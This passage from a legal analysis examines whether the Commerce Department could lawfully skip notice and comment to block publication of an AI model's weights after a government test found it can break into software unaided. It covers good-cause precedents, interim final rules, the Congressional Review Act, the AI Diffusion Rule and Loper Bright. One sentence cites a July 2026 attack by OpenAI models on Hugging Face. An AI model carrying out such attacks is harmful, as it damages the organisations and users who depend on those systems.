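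Other facts would help the company. If CAISI had already published its findings, Commerce could hardly argue that public discussion would expose secrets. The public has also debated the risks of open weights for years, which makes the case resemble *Zhang*. And if a foreign developer had released an equally capable model the week before, Commerce would find it harder to blame any international harm on the comment period.

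The example rule also invites comments for 60 days after it takes effect. In *E.B.*, Kelly thought that a similar invitation defeated the State Department's claim that comments would expose sensitive information. Commerce would face the same objection if it relied on secrecy. It could still argue that taking comments beforehand would cause harmful delay, because comments taken after the licence requirement is in force don't delay it.

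Whatever the evidence, Commerce would have to put its reasons in Thursday's document. A court judges a rule on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers could not supply a diplomatic reason for the first time at the hearing. A sworn statement from a State Department official would help to support the reasons given. Kelly remarked on the absence of one in *E.B.*

The choice of court matters too. A company based in California could sue there, but *Yassini* would give the government an appeals court precedent for the consequences test. The company would do better to sue in Washington, D.C., where *E.B.* and *Amica* both favour its position, although the appeals court there has not decided whether to accept the test. Commerce would therefore take a serious risk by relying on this exemption alone. The danger from the model fits more naturally under good cause, which does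 not require a threat to foreign relations.

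## The good cause exemption from notice and comment

To claim good cause for Version B, Commerce would need evidence that taking comments first would do serious harm. Agencies often claim good cause. GAO figures cited by the Congressional Research Service imply that they did so for about 27% of the rules they published between 2003 and 2010. Courts read the exemption narrowly, and when they reject a claim they usually fault the agency's evidence.

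### The three grounds

Section 553(b)(B) lets an agency skip notice and comment when it "for good cause finds" that they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

Comment is impracticable when waiting for it would prevent an agency from doing its job in time. The Justice Department's 1947 manual on the APA, which Hart-Curran and Kranz quote, gives the example of aviation regulators who learn from a crash investigation that a safety rule must change without delay. Commerce would argue that it can't wait either, because the company plans to publish on Friday, long before a comment period could end.

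Comment is unnecessary when the public has little or nothing to say, either because the change is minor or because the law leaves the agency no choice. Commerce could not use this ground for a disputed rule that covers every developer and hosting site.

The third ground applies when the comment process itself would harm the public. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had skipped comment to give one engine maker quick relief from an emissions standard. The D.C. Circuit rejected the agency's claim, requiring more than a showing that the public would benefit from having the rule sooner. An agency could say that of almost any rule it believes in. Courts rarely separate this ground from impracticability, and agencies usually claim both.

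Whichever ground it chooses, the agency must put its finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule itself.

An agency needs a separate finding under section 553(d)(3) to skip the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. That provision also requires "good cause" but does not list the three grounds, and some courts apply an easier test, weighing the need for immediate action against fairness to people who need time to prepare. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan* (1992), the Ninth Circuit found good cause to skip the wait but not to skip comment. Two appeals courts have held that when an agency breaks only the 30-day requirement, the rule has no effect for those 30 days. That is a mild penalty for most rules, but it would defeat the purpose of the example rule because the company could publish the weights on the first day.

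### How closely courts check the finding

Appeals courts have used three standards to review an agency's finding of good cause. The Sixth Circuit has decided for itself whether good cause existed, without deferring to the agency. The Fifth Circuit has asked only whether the agency's finding was reasonable and reasonably explained. The D.C. Circuit decides the legal question itself but defers to the agency on facts. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Supreme Court's 2024 decision ending Chevron deference probably makes the D.C. Circuit's approach the national one.

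The choice of standard may matter less than it seems. In 2006 Congress required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General decide whether the requirement covered people convicted before the law. Seven months later the Attorney General extended it to those people immediately, without taking comment, to protect the public. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits applied different standards and both found no good cause. At least three other appeals courts also found none, while the Fourth and Eleventh Circuits found good cause. The Third Circuit explained that an agency cannot rely on the general safety purpose of its statute and must identify a particular harm that the delay would cause.

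To invoke good cause, Commerce would have to describe what the specific model can do and what would probably happen during a comment period. A general claim that advanced AI threatens national security would probably fail, even before a deferential judge.

### Threats to life

Agencies' good cause claims do best when lives are at risk. The government's most helpful precedent is *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). In January 2003, aviation and security officials issued rules, effective immediately, that took away a pilot's licence once the Transportation Security Administration found the pilot to be a security threat. Two Saudi pilots who lost their US licences objected that the agencies had not taken comments. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government because officials had a legitimate fear of further attacks using aircraft and delay could have caused serious harm. The court did not require evidence of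 a specific plot, and it upheld the rules even though they came 16 months after September 11.

Other courts have found good cause for air tour rules that followed seven helicopter accidents in Hawaii in nine months, and for rules providing aid to repair telephone networks after hurricanes. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court found good cause for a rule requiring healthcare workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19 before an expected winter surge.

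In most of these cases the harm had already happened at least once. In the example, nobody has yet attacked a hospital with the model, and CAISI's test shows only what the model is able to do. Commerce could strengthen its case by citing the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it would still have to explain why criminals would use this model and why they would do so within weeks.

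### Money, deadlines and delay

Financial emergencies are harder to prove. In *Sorenson v. FCC* (2014), the Federal Communications Commission had issued interim rules without comment to curb spending on captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss, saying that the fund that paid for the calls was running out. The D.C. Circuit found that unsustainable spending was a cause for concern but "hardly a crisis", and that the commission had not supported its claim. The court left open whether a real fiscal calamity could qualify as good cause.

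The D.C. Circuit accepted economic emergencies as good cause in two cases in the early 1980s, one involving federal employees' health insurance and the other the poultry market. In both, an unexpected court decision had forced the agency to act quickly. Commerce could cite these cases if it had evidence that a wave of computer break-ins would shut down banks or payment systems. After *Sorenson*, it would need estimates to support that claim and would have little time to produce them.

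A deadline set by Congress, a shortage of staff, or a rule's temporary status is not good cause by itself, but several such reasons together can be enough. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the D.C. Circuit excused an agency from notice and comment because it had to write a complicated set of rules quickly with three full-time employees. In a 1987 case about electricity regulation, the court gave weight to the short life of an interim rule and to the record the agency had already compiled. Commerce could strengthen its claim of good cause by setting an early expiry date and compiling a record of comments before it issues the rule.

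An agency also cannot claim good cause based on an emergency that its own delay created. The Ninth Circuit rejected good cause for an aviation safety rule that officials took two years to issue, and a trial court in California collected decisions rejecting good cause after delays of six to eight months. But in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation. *Jifry* is hard to fit into this pattern, unless a continuing terrorist threat excuses a delay that an ordinary safety problem would not.

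### When announcing a rule would cause a rush

Proposing a rule can prompt people to do the harmful thing while it is still legal. Agencies won on this argument during the oil crisis of the 1970s. A special federal appeals court for energy cases accepted that companies would withhold oil if they knew a price increase was coming, and would hurry to raise prices if they knew a freeze was coming.

Later courts required more evidence. In *Tennessee Gas Pipeline v. FERC* (1992), energy regulators feared that pipeline companies would rush to build environmentally damaging projects before stricter requirements took effect. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument because companies can change prices quickly but plan construction long in advance, and the regulators had no evidence that anyone would or could speed up. The Ninth Circuit twice refused to accept that notice of new asylum rules would cause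 a surge at the border. It reasoned that advance notice of almost any restriction leads some people to act early, so accepting an unsupported prediction of a rush would let agencies avoid comment most of the time.

Releasing a finished model is much more like changing a price than building a pipeline, because the developer can upload the file within hours.

### *Rivera Lujan* and the surge of truck drivers

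A recent test of this argument came from trucking. States issue "non-domiciled" commercial driving licences to some foreign nationals who live in the United States but have their permanent home abroad. On September 29, 2025, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) issued an interim final rule limiting these licences to holders of three types of visa. The agency cited fatal crashes that year and states' inability to check foreign driving records.

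The agency predicted that a proposal would cause a "concentrated surge" of applications from drivers about to become ineligible. It had some data to support this. After it announced in June 2021 that new training requirements would apply from February 2022, the number of licences issued nearly doubled in the month before the deadline.

In *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2025), a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one on November 13, 2025 to suspend the whole rule. It found that the challengers would probably succeed in arguing that the agency lacked good cause, mainly because of what the agency had written in its own notice. The FMCSA had conceded that there was "not sufficient evidence" from rigorous studies to show a measurable link between a driver's home country and safety in the United States. Holders of these licences made up about 5% of commercial drivers,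 but the five fatal crashes the agency listed were about 0.2% of the 2,399 fatal truck and bus crashes recorded by late September. At the average rate, these drivers would have been involved in about 120. The agency also expected less experienced drivers to replace the ones it excluded, so the judges doubted that the rule would make the roads safer.

They found two other probable defects. The agency had not consulted the states, as the licensing statute requires, and it had called the costs to drivers trivial but elsewhere described the licence as a valuable credential.

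Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that the surge alone established good cause and that judges should hesitate to reject an agency's prediction of how people will react to its rules. The 2021 figures showed that a rush had happened before. She also objected to the 0.2% figure, because the FMCSA had reported "at least" five crashes and never claimed the list was complete.

Her criticism of the figure is fair, and the majority did not discuss the surge. But the precedents she cited let an agency skip comment when notice would cause behaviour that harms the public. If the agency could not show that these drivers were more dangerous than others, it had not shown that a surge of them would do harm. That reasoning supports the majority's result, although the judges should have stated it.

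The FMCSA then received more than 8,000 comments and consulted the states. Its final rule, *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), was issued in February 2026, kept the restrictions with minor changes, and took effect on March 16. The challengers again asked the court to suspend the rule. A different D.C. Circuit panel refused in May, again by two votes to one, in *Rivera Lujan v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas explained that the agency had followed the proper procedure and improved its reasoning. The agency now relied on the gap in foreign driving records and described the crashes as merely illustrative.

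Besides the comments, a change in judges probably contributed to the different result. Judge Robert Wilkins sat on both panels and would have suspended the rule both times, but the other two judges were different.

The court had not decided whether the final rule is lawful as of mid-November 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*. It heard argument on September 15 (Rose, 2026, *Trump administration's crackdown on immigrant truckers rolls into appeals court*). The judges questioned whether the department had justified the rule on safety grounds or had relied too much on immigration status, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*. On November 13 another appeals court ruled for New York in a funding dispute over these licences, but it applied the older regulations and did not decide whether the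 new ones are valid.

### The 2025 directive to repeal rules without comment

The Trump administration has also tried to use good cause to repeal regulations quickly. The White House memorandum *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (April 9, 2025) told agencies to repeal regulations that clearly exceed their powers, skipping comment where good cause allows, and listed ten Supreme Court decisions for them to apply. It argued that keeping an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog supported the effort, arguing that many regulations exceed the limits Congress set.

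Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had relied on this theory by June 2026, so courts have mostly ruled on related arguments. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit said that the public should have a chance to comment on whether a regulation is defective. In 2020 it allowed the Interior Department to withdraw rules without comment, but only after a court had held that the department issued them improperly. A Texas judge ruled in 2025 that the government had to take comments on a new interpretation of a statute. In December 2025 a Massachusetts judge struck down a pause on wind energy permits because agencies had offered no real reason for it beyond the President's instruction.

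The administration can draw some support from an early 2026 D.C. Circuit decision, which excused an agency from fully explaining a policy change because the judges agreed that the law required the change. That reasoning would not cover the many cases in which an agency could repair a regulation instead of repealing it. Overall, the directive is weak support for skipping comment when only the agency has decided that its regulation is unlawful.

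The directive could matter to the example rule if a new administration opposed licensing. That administration might declare the rule unlawful and repeal it immediately. The 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that lifts a restriction, but the agency would still need good cause to skip comment. If a court found that the agency lacked good cause, it could restore the licence requirement but could not retrieve weights that the company had posted in the meantime.

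### Applying the exemption to Version B

Commerce's case for Version B is much stronger than the FMCSA's was. The FMCSA had to predict a rush from an earlier one, whereas the AI company has announced its publication date. Nobody can recall a downloaded file, whereas states can revoke driving licences, and Rahman reports that federal pressure had led them to revoke more than 28,000 by May 2026. The Ninth Circuit worried about agencies citing temporary increases in the conduct they want to restrict, but here a single upload during the comment period would permanently defeat the rule for that model.

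This argument covers only the model the company is about to release. To justify an industry-wide rule, Commerce would need evidence that other developers have similar models and might hurry to publish them.

The company's best reply would be that Commerce had time to seek comment. If CAISI had tested an early version of the model in September and Commerce did nothing until the week of the release, a judge could conclude that the department had created its own emergency. Even on the facts of the example, the company would argue that officials could have asked for public comment while they drafted most of the rule in advance. Commerce could answer that it had no dangerous model to regulate until Monday, but a much better answer would be that it had already taken comments on the draft.

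Commerce's case for good cause would be even weaker if similar weights were already available elsewhere on the internet. Attackers could use those instead, just as other drivers would have replaced the ones the FMCSA excluded, so the restriction might prevent no harm. Commerce would have to show that the new model can do something the available ones cannot. Even then, it should claim only that the restriction would delay harm, and explain how defenders would use the time.

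The rule's scope also matters because CAISI evaluated only one model. A rule covering every model that can help find software flaws would include hundreds of ordinary programming tools that nobody had shown to be dangerous, and the emergency would not justify denying their developers the chance to comment. Commerce could avoid this problem by using CAISI's test to define the capability the rule covers.

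The emergency would also largely disappear if the company offered to postpone the release. Commerce should therefore ask, and record the answer.

### What the notice would have to say

A defensible notice would set out these facts in the rule and put the supporting data in a public file. The following draft uses invented details:

1. On Monday CAISI found that the model can break into widely used software without human help. The public file gives the number of attempts and successes and states that the test network had no active defenders.
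2. CAISI ran the same test on the most capable models available for download, and none of them succeeded.
3. The developer plans to publish the weights on Friday. On Monday Commerce asked it to wait 60 days, and it refused.
4. Nobody can recall published weights. The fastest ordinary rulemaking takes 66 days, so a comment period would end after the harm had become irreversible.
5. Software makers need about eight weeks to repair the flaws that the model exploits. Until then, anyone with the weights could use them against hospitals and power companies, and criminal groups have exploited flaws of this kind within days.
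6. Commerce first learned of this ability on Monday. It took comments on a general version of this rule in the spring and has considered them.
7. Two other US developers hold unpublished models that pass the same test and could post them within hours. The licence requirement covers models that pass the test and no others.
8. The rule must take effect immediately for the same reasons. Developers need no time to prepare, because they comply by not uploading a file. Hosting sites have seven days before they face penalties for files that users upload without their knowledge.
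9. The rule expires after 180 days unless Commerce replaces it with a final rule that responds to comments.

For a major rule, the notice would also need the separate finding under the Congressional Review Act.

An agency should admit the limits of its evidence, but the FMCSA lost partly because it admitted that it could not show the danger its rule depended on. Commerce can concede that a defended network would be harder to attack, but if it conceded that the test provides no evidence about real networks, it would lose its basis for claiming an emergency.

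The fifth item, on what would happen during the comment period, is probably the hardest to support in three days. CAISI can measure what a model does in a test, but estimates of repair times and criminal behaviour have to come from software companies and investigators. Without those estimates, a judge could accept the entire evaluation and still find, as in *Sorenson*, that Commerce had described a cause for concern but only asserted a crisis. Version B would probably survive a challenge to the missing comment period if Commerce provided the estimates and no equivalent model was already online.

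## Interim final rules: taking effect first and hearing comments afterwards

Both versions of the example rule are interim final rules. The APA does not contain that term, and such a rule is legally final from its first day, so anyone it harms can sue at once. The label does not let the agency skip the proposal, so Version B would still need good cause or the foreign affairs exemption, and Version A would still depend on ECRA. BIS doesn't always use the label. It called its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) a final rule.

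### From draft to final rule

BIS usually starts work on an export rule with its counterparts in the State, Defense and Energy departments, and a complicated rule can take them a year. Under Executive Order 12866, a significant draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews rules. The order exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs functions, but not rules on exports of non-defence goods, so BIS can't avoid review by saying its rule concerns foreign affairs.

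OIRA ordinarily has up to 90 days to review a rule, and it can extend that period. In an emergency, the agency must notify OIRA as soon as possible and follow the usual steps as far as practicable, so the White House could clear a rule in hours if it wanted to. A company could not sue over a skipped review, because the order creates no rights that courts can enforce. The White House can also stop a rule it opposes. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reports that BIS sent OIRA a final rule on AI exports on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later for unknown reasons.

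Next, the agency files the rule with the Office of the Federal Register, which puts it on public display before printing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes makes a rule effective before it is printed. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, 2024, three days before publication. The Federal Register statute generally treats filing for public inspection as notice to those affected. An agency in a hurry should also send the text directly to the companies it most wants to bind, to remove any doubt that they had actual notice.

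The public comments after an interim final rule takes effect. The agency is then supposed to issue a final rule that keeps, changes or drops the interim one, but the APA sets no deadline, and the interim rule stays in force if the agency never issues a final one. BIS restricted exports of advanced chips in an interim final rule in October 2022. A year later it issued a second interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). An agency can also suspend an interim rule abruptly. In September 2025 BIS issued an interim rule extending its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended it that November for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

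### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send a copy of any rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule takes effect. OIRA decides whether the rule is major. The 60-day wait for a major rule runs from the day it is published or the day Congress receives it, whichever is later.

An agency can waive the wait by finding good cause on any of the APA's three grounds and stating that finding in the rule itself. If Version A were major, Commerce would therefore need to include a finding to waive the wait, even though ECRA exempts it from making one under the APA. The President can also waive the wait by executive order, for example because national security requires it. Courts can't review that order either. Most appeals courts that have considered the question have also refused to hear complaints that an agency never sent its rule to Congress.

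Congress can cancel a rule by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. For a limited period, senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority in each house is enough to pass it. But the President can veto it, and probably would if the current administration had just issued the rule. That is why most successful disapprovals have come soon after a change of President.

If Congress disapproved the example rule, the law would treat it as though it had never taken effect. A company that had posted its weights despite the rule would have a strong defence against penalties. Commerce also could not reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passed a new law allowing it. This could prevent Commerce from restricting the next dangerous model.

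The Act does not cover rules of "particular applicability", which GAO describes as rules that address an identified entity and take account of facts specific to it. An is-informed letter to one AI company would probably fall within this exception, so Congress would have no fast procedure for cancelling it.

### Whether later comments cure a missing proposal

Suppose a court finds that Commerce had no exemption when it issued Version B. Commerce would answer that it was taking comments anyway.

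Appeals courts traditionally rejected this answer. In 1979 several of them reviewed lists of areas that failed air quality standards, which the Environmental Protection Agency had issued without prior comment. In *Sharon Steel v. EPA*, the Third Circuit reasoned that if later comments could cure the violation, agencies could ignore at will Congress's decision that comments should come first. The Fifth Circuit added in *U.S. Steel v. EPA* that people need to be heard early, while the agency is still likely to consider alternatives seriously.

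Some courts then made an exception for agencies that had kept an "open mind". In *Levesque v. Block* (1983), a food stamp case, the First Circuit held an interim rule invalid but upheld the final rule that replaced it, because the agency's replies showed that it had taken the comments seriously. The test addressed the concern that officials tend to defend what they have already done. Its weakness was that judges had to guess at officials' state of mind, since even an open-minded agency could reject every comment as unconvincing.

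The Supreme Court rejected the test in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). In October 2017, federal agencies had issued two interim final rules that took effect immediately and let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their workers' health insurance. The agencies took comments and issued nearly identical final rules in November 2018. Pennsylvania and New Jersey sued, and the Third Circuit upheld an order blocking the final rules, partly because the agencies had not shown an open mind.

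Justice Thomas, writing for five justices, held that the agencies had followed the required procedure. The interim rules contained everything that section 553 requires in a notice of proposed rulemaking, so their different title did not matter. The agencies had then considered comments, explained the final rules and published them at least 30 days before they took effect. The APA requires nothing more, and the Court refused to let judges add an open-mindedness requirement.

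This helps Commerce defend the final rule but not the interim one. The Court expressly did not decide whether the agencies had good cause to issue the interim rules, which a trial judge had blocked in December 2017. If inviting comments later were enough to justify immediate effect, no agency would ever need good cause. After *Little Sisters*, a court likewise suspended the interim rule on truck drivers' licences but declined to suspend the final rule that followed comments.

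If a court blocks the interim rule, Commerce could lose control over that model altogether, whereas most agencies would face only a delay. If the judge rules in December, comments received in January would come too late to cure the defect and would only help Commerce defend a permanent rule for later models.

A court can set aside a final rule even if the agency followed a valid procedure. In August 2025 a Pennsylvania trial judge set aside the contraception rules because the agencies had not adequately justified them.

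Commerce could also argue that skipping comment was harmless. Section 706 of the APA requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", so they should not set aside an agency's action over a mistake that made no difference. In *Little Sisters*, the Court added that the states had not shown any harm from the document's title. The challenger generally has to show prejudice, but courts are reluctant to call a complete lack of comment harmless. The D.C. Circuit held in *Sugar Cane Growers v. Veneman* (2002) that a complete failure to take comments is not harmless if there is any uncertainty about its effect. Otherwise, challengers would have to prove what they would have said and that it would have changed the rule.

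The Ninth Circuit has been more forgiving. In *Riverbend Farms*, it found that the Agriculture Department lacked good cause to skip comment on limits on orange sales, but it upheld the limits because the industry had long known about and taken part in the weekly meetings that set them. Commerce could make a similar argument if it had taken comments on a draft of the example rule months earlier and the company had submitted some. The argument would be much weaker if the emergency rule differed from the draft on a point the company cared about.

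### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has issued one rule that directly controlled model weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It appeared in the Federal Register on January 15, five days before President Biden left office, with an effective date of January 13. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also required one to export the weights of closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights, if training had used more than 10^26 computational operations.

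BIS chose training computation because it correlates with a model's performance. It did not restrict smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable ones. For models above the threshold, BIS planned to refuse most licence applications. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could gain permanent use of the model's abilities, and that the spread of copies would then be hard to stop. Companies headquartered in the United States and 18 allied or partner destinations could receive weights without a licence in most countries if they met security conditions.

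The same argument about copying applies even more strongly to open weights, but BIS exempted them. It gave three reasons:

1. It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations.
2. The best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones.
3. "For now", the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies could build products such as translation tools that the large developers had not built.

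The exemption also limited the control on closed models. BIS did not require a licence for a closed model less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal it. Under this rule, the example company could have published its model without a licence, and the release would also have ended the control on any weaker closed models.

The company would quote these reasons against the example rule. Commerce could reply that BIS had limited them to conditions at the time and promised to keep monitoring the risks. CAISI's finding would answer the second reason, since the new model can do something that no downloadable model can. Commerce would still have to address the third reason by explaining why the danger now outweighs the benefits to researchers and small companies.

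The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the AI Diffusion Rule effective immediately but gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply, and until January 2026 for some security conditions. BIS explained that ECRA calls for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules, and that companies needed time to study this one and comment before they had to obey it. Some parts applied at once, such as licence exceptions that companies could use, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

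The delay did not give BIS time to consider the last comments before the duties began, because the comment period also ended on May 15. The Federal Register entry from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 comments by mid-May.

On May 13, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) found the rule still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. This caused confusion because the rule had rewritten earlier chip controls. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to issue guidance confirming that its 2023 licence requirement still covered the overseas subsidiaries of companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

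Commerce told GAO that the announcement only described how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, concluding in May 2026 that a blanket policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a rule, because Commerce had not taken the steps to carry it out. Pillsbury reported that BIS had neither submitted the announcement nor said whether it would. The Senate record of May 18, 2026, copied by congress.wiki (2026), reprints GAO's decision. Under Senate practice, printing the decision there can open the period for disapproving a rule that an agency never submitted.

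### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Commerce formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in another interim final rule on November 19, 2026, about eighteen months after announcing that it would. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule deletes 4E091, the entry for model weights, but keeps some of the chip provisions. No entry specifically for the weights of advanced AI models has replaced 4E091, so Version A would need to create one.

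The November rule is mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they could not import. It requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but excludes many US-headquartered buyers.

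BIS accepted no comments on the text before it took effect. BIS rules under ECRA customarily cite section 4821 for the exemption from notice, comment and delayed effect. The comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Data centres that were already serving the affected customers have until February 17, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. BIS therefore has four weeks after comments close to correct that part of the rule before the deadline. It had no such interval with the AI Diffusion Rule.

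The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* had never seen such a thing from BIS.

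That is probably lawful, since ECRA's powers belong to the President and Commerce issued the rule. It suggests that an emergency rule on model weights need not wait for BIS to draft it. In Version B, though, outside authorship would let the company argue that Commerce had signed someone else's decision without exercising its own judgement.

### The form and timetable of Version A

These precedents suggest that Commerce could act slightly faster than the example assumes, by making the rule effective when it goes on public display. A workable timetable would look like this:

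| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday | Commerce alerts OIRA, asks the company to postpone the release and, if it refuses, sends an is-informed letter |
| Wednesday | Commerce notifies the two committees named in ECRA, sends the rule to Congress and GAO, and puts it on public display with immediate effect. It also sends the text to the company and the main hosting sites |
| Thursday | The Federal Register publishes the rule, and the comment period begins |
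| Day 60 | Comments close |
| Day 180 | The restriction expires unless Commerce has issued a final rule that responds to the comments |

Commerce could not delay compliance with the ban itself, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the company would publish during the delay. But it could delay the other duties and read the comments before those duties began. For example, hosting sites might have 90 days to check models that users had already uploaded, as existing data centres do under the November rule.

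ECRA does not require an expiry date, but Commerce should include one because an interim rule can lead to another interim rule instead of a final one, as happened with BIS's chip controls. The protection would be modest, since Commerce could renew the restriction on day 179 without taking comments. But it would have to publish a decision to renew the restriction and could not leave it in place by doing nothing.

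The end of the AI Diffusion Rule also shows how easily Version A could fail. If a later Commerce Secretary announced in a press release that the department would no longer enforce Version A, the company could post the weights that afternoon. The company would take some risk, because the rule would still be in effect and a later administration might seek penalties. GAO could again conclude that Commerce should have told Congress first, but it issued its decision on the 2025 announcement a year later. If it took that long again, people all over the world would have copies of the model by the time it ruled.

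## Reading the statute without Chevron deference

Even if Commerce follows the right procedure, the example rule is valid only if the statute behind it covers publishing model weights. ECRA lets Commerce license "exports" of "items" but does not mention weights. From 1984 to 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear word, but judges now look for the best reading themselves.

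### From Chevron to Loper Bright

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the Clean Air Act, which regulated each "stationary source" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat all the equipment in a plant as one source. The Supreme Court upheld that reading and set out a two-step test. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question, and if it had, Congress's answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the words differently. The Court later justified this deference by presuming that Congress wants agencies to resolve the ambiguities it leaves.

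Commerce would have done well under that test, because calling weights "technology" is at least a permissible reading of ECRA.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), six Supreme Court justices overruled *Chevron* in a case brought by herring fishers against a rule that made them pay for observers on their boats. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". *Chevron* presumed that Congress wanted agencies to resolve ambiguities in the statutes they administer. Roberts called this a fiction because many ambiguities are accidental, and wrote that every statute has a best reading that judges must find. Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought Congress would usually prefer an expert agency to fill the gaps. Roberts answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its reading.

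An agency's view can therefore still persuade a court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), its weight depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Readings that an agency adopted soon after the statute passed and has kept since may be especially useful. A reading that Commerce first announced in a three-day emergency would carry little weight under this test. Roberts cited a 1944 case in which the Court refused to defer to the wartime price administrator, whose view had "hardly seasoned or broadened into a settled administrative practice".

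The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* predicts that the decision will matter much more in the lower courts than at the Supreme Court, which had not deferred under Chevron since 2016. The AI company's emergency suit would start in a lower court.

### What Congress left to officials

Congress can still give an agency discretion to define a term, fill in the details of a statutory scheme, or do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of the Court's examples is a labour law that exempts certain domestic workers "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary". A judge then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it.

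This matters for ECRA because the statute gives officials broad authority. Congress defined "item", "export" and "technology", then let officials choose which items to control, for which destinations and on what terms. Under section 4817, officials also judge whether a technology is essential to national security. A court applying *Loper Bright* would decide for itself whether posting weights is an export of an item. If it is, Commerce would have wide discretion to decide whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need a licence.

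Courts also still defer to agencies on facts, because section 706 sets separate and more lenient standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and factual findings. They may defer further in security cases. Donohue cites a March 2025 decision on sanctions, *Goetz v. Palluconi*, in which a Washington trial court said judges must respect the factual inferences the government draws in international affairs. The company would therefore do better to dispute the meaning of "export" than to argue that CAISI had misjudged the model.

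### *Van Loon* and unchangeable code

Five months after *Loper Bright*, the Fifth Circuit applied it to software in *Van Loon*, a case about sanctions on the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash. The service used "smart contracts", programs that run automatically on the Ethereum network. Some smart contracts can be changed, but an immutable one "cannot be altered or removed from the blockchain", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Six users sued, arguing that immutable smart contracts were not "property" under IEEPA.

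The challengers lost in the trial court. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the appeals court held that the trial judge was wrong to give the Treasury "heightened deference". It found that the programs were not property, because nobody can own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury's regulations defined property broadly enough to include contracts and services, but the court held that the programs were neither. The judges recognised that criminals could exploit the service, but left it to Congress to update the statute.

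It is hard to say how much the end of Chevron changed the result. The Fifth Circuit thought the ordinary meaning of "property" was plain, so the Treasury would have lost at Chevron's first step. But under Chevron, a judge who found the word ambiguous could have accepted the Treasury's regulations without deciding which reading was best.

Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) describes the ruling's formal effect as narrow because it binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit and covers only immutable contracts. Weights also differ from those contracts because someone who downloads a model can alter the copy, delete it or keep it from other people. Each copy therefore belongs to somebody, even though nobody controls them all. A court could follow *Van Loon* and still treat the AI company's file as property. The government would then face the harder problem of finding a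 foreign interest in the file. Version A does not rely on the word "property", because ECRA covers items.

### Whether weights are an "item"

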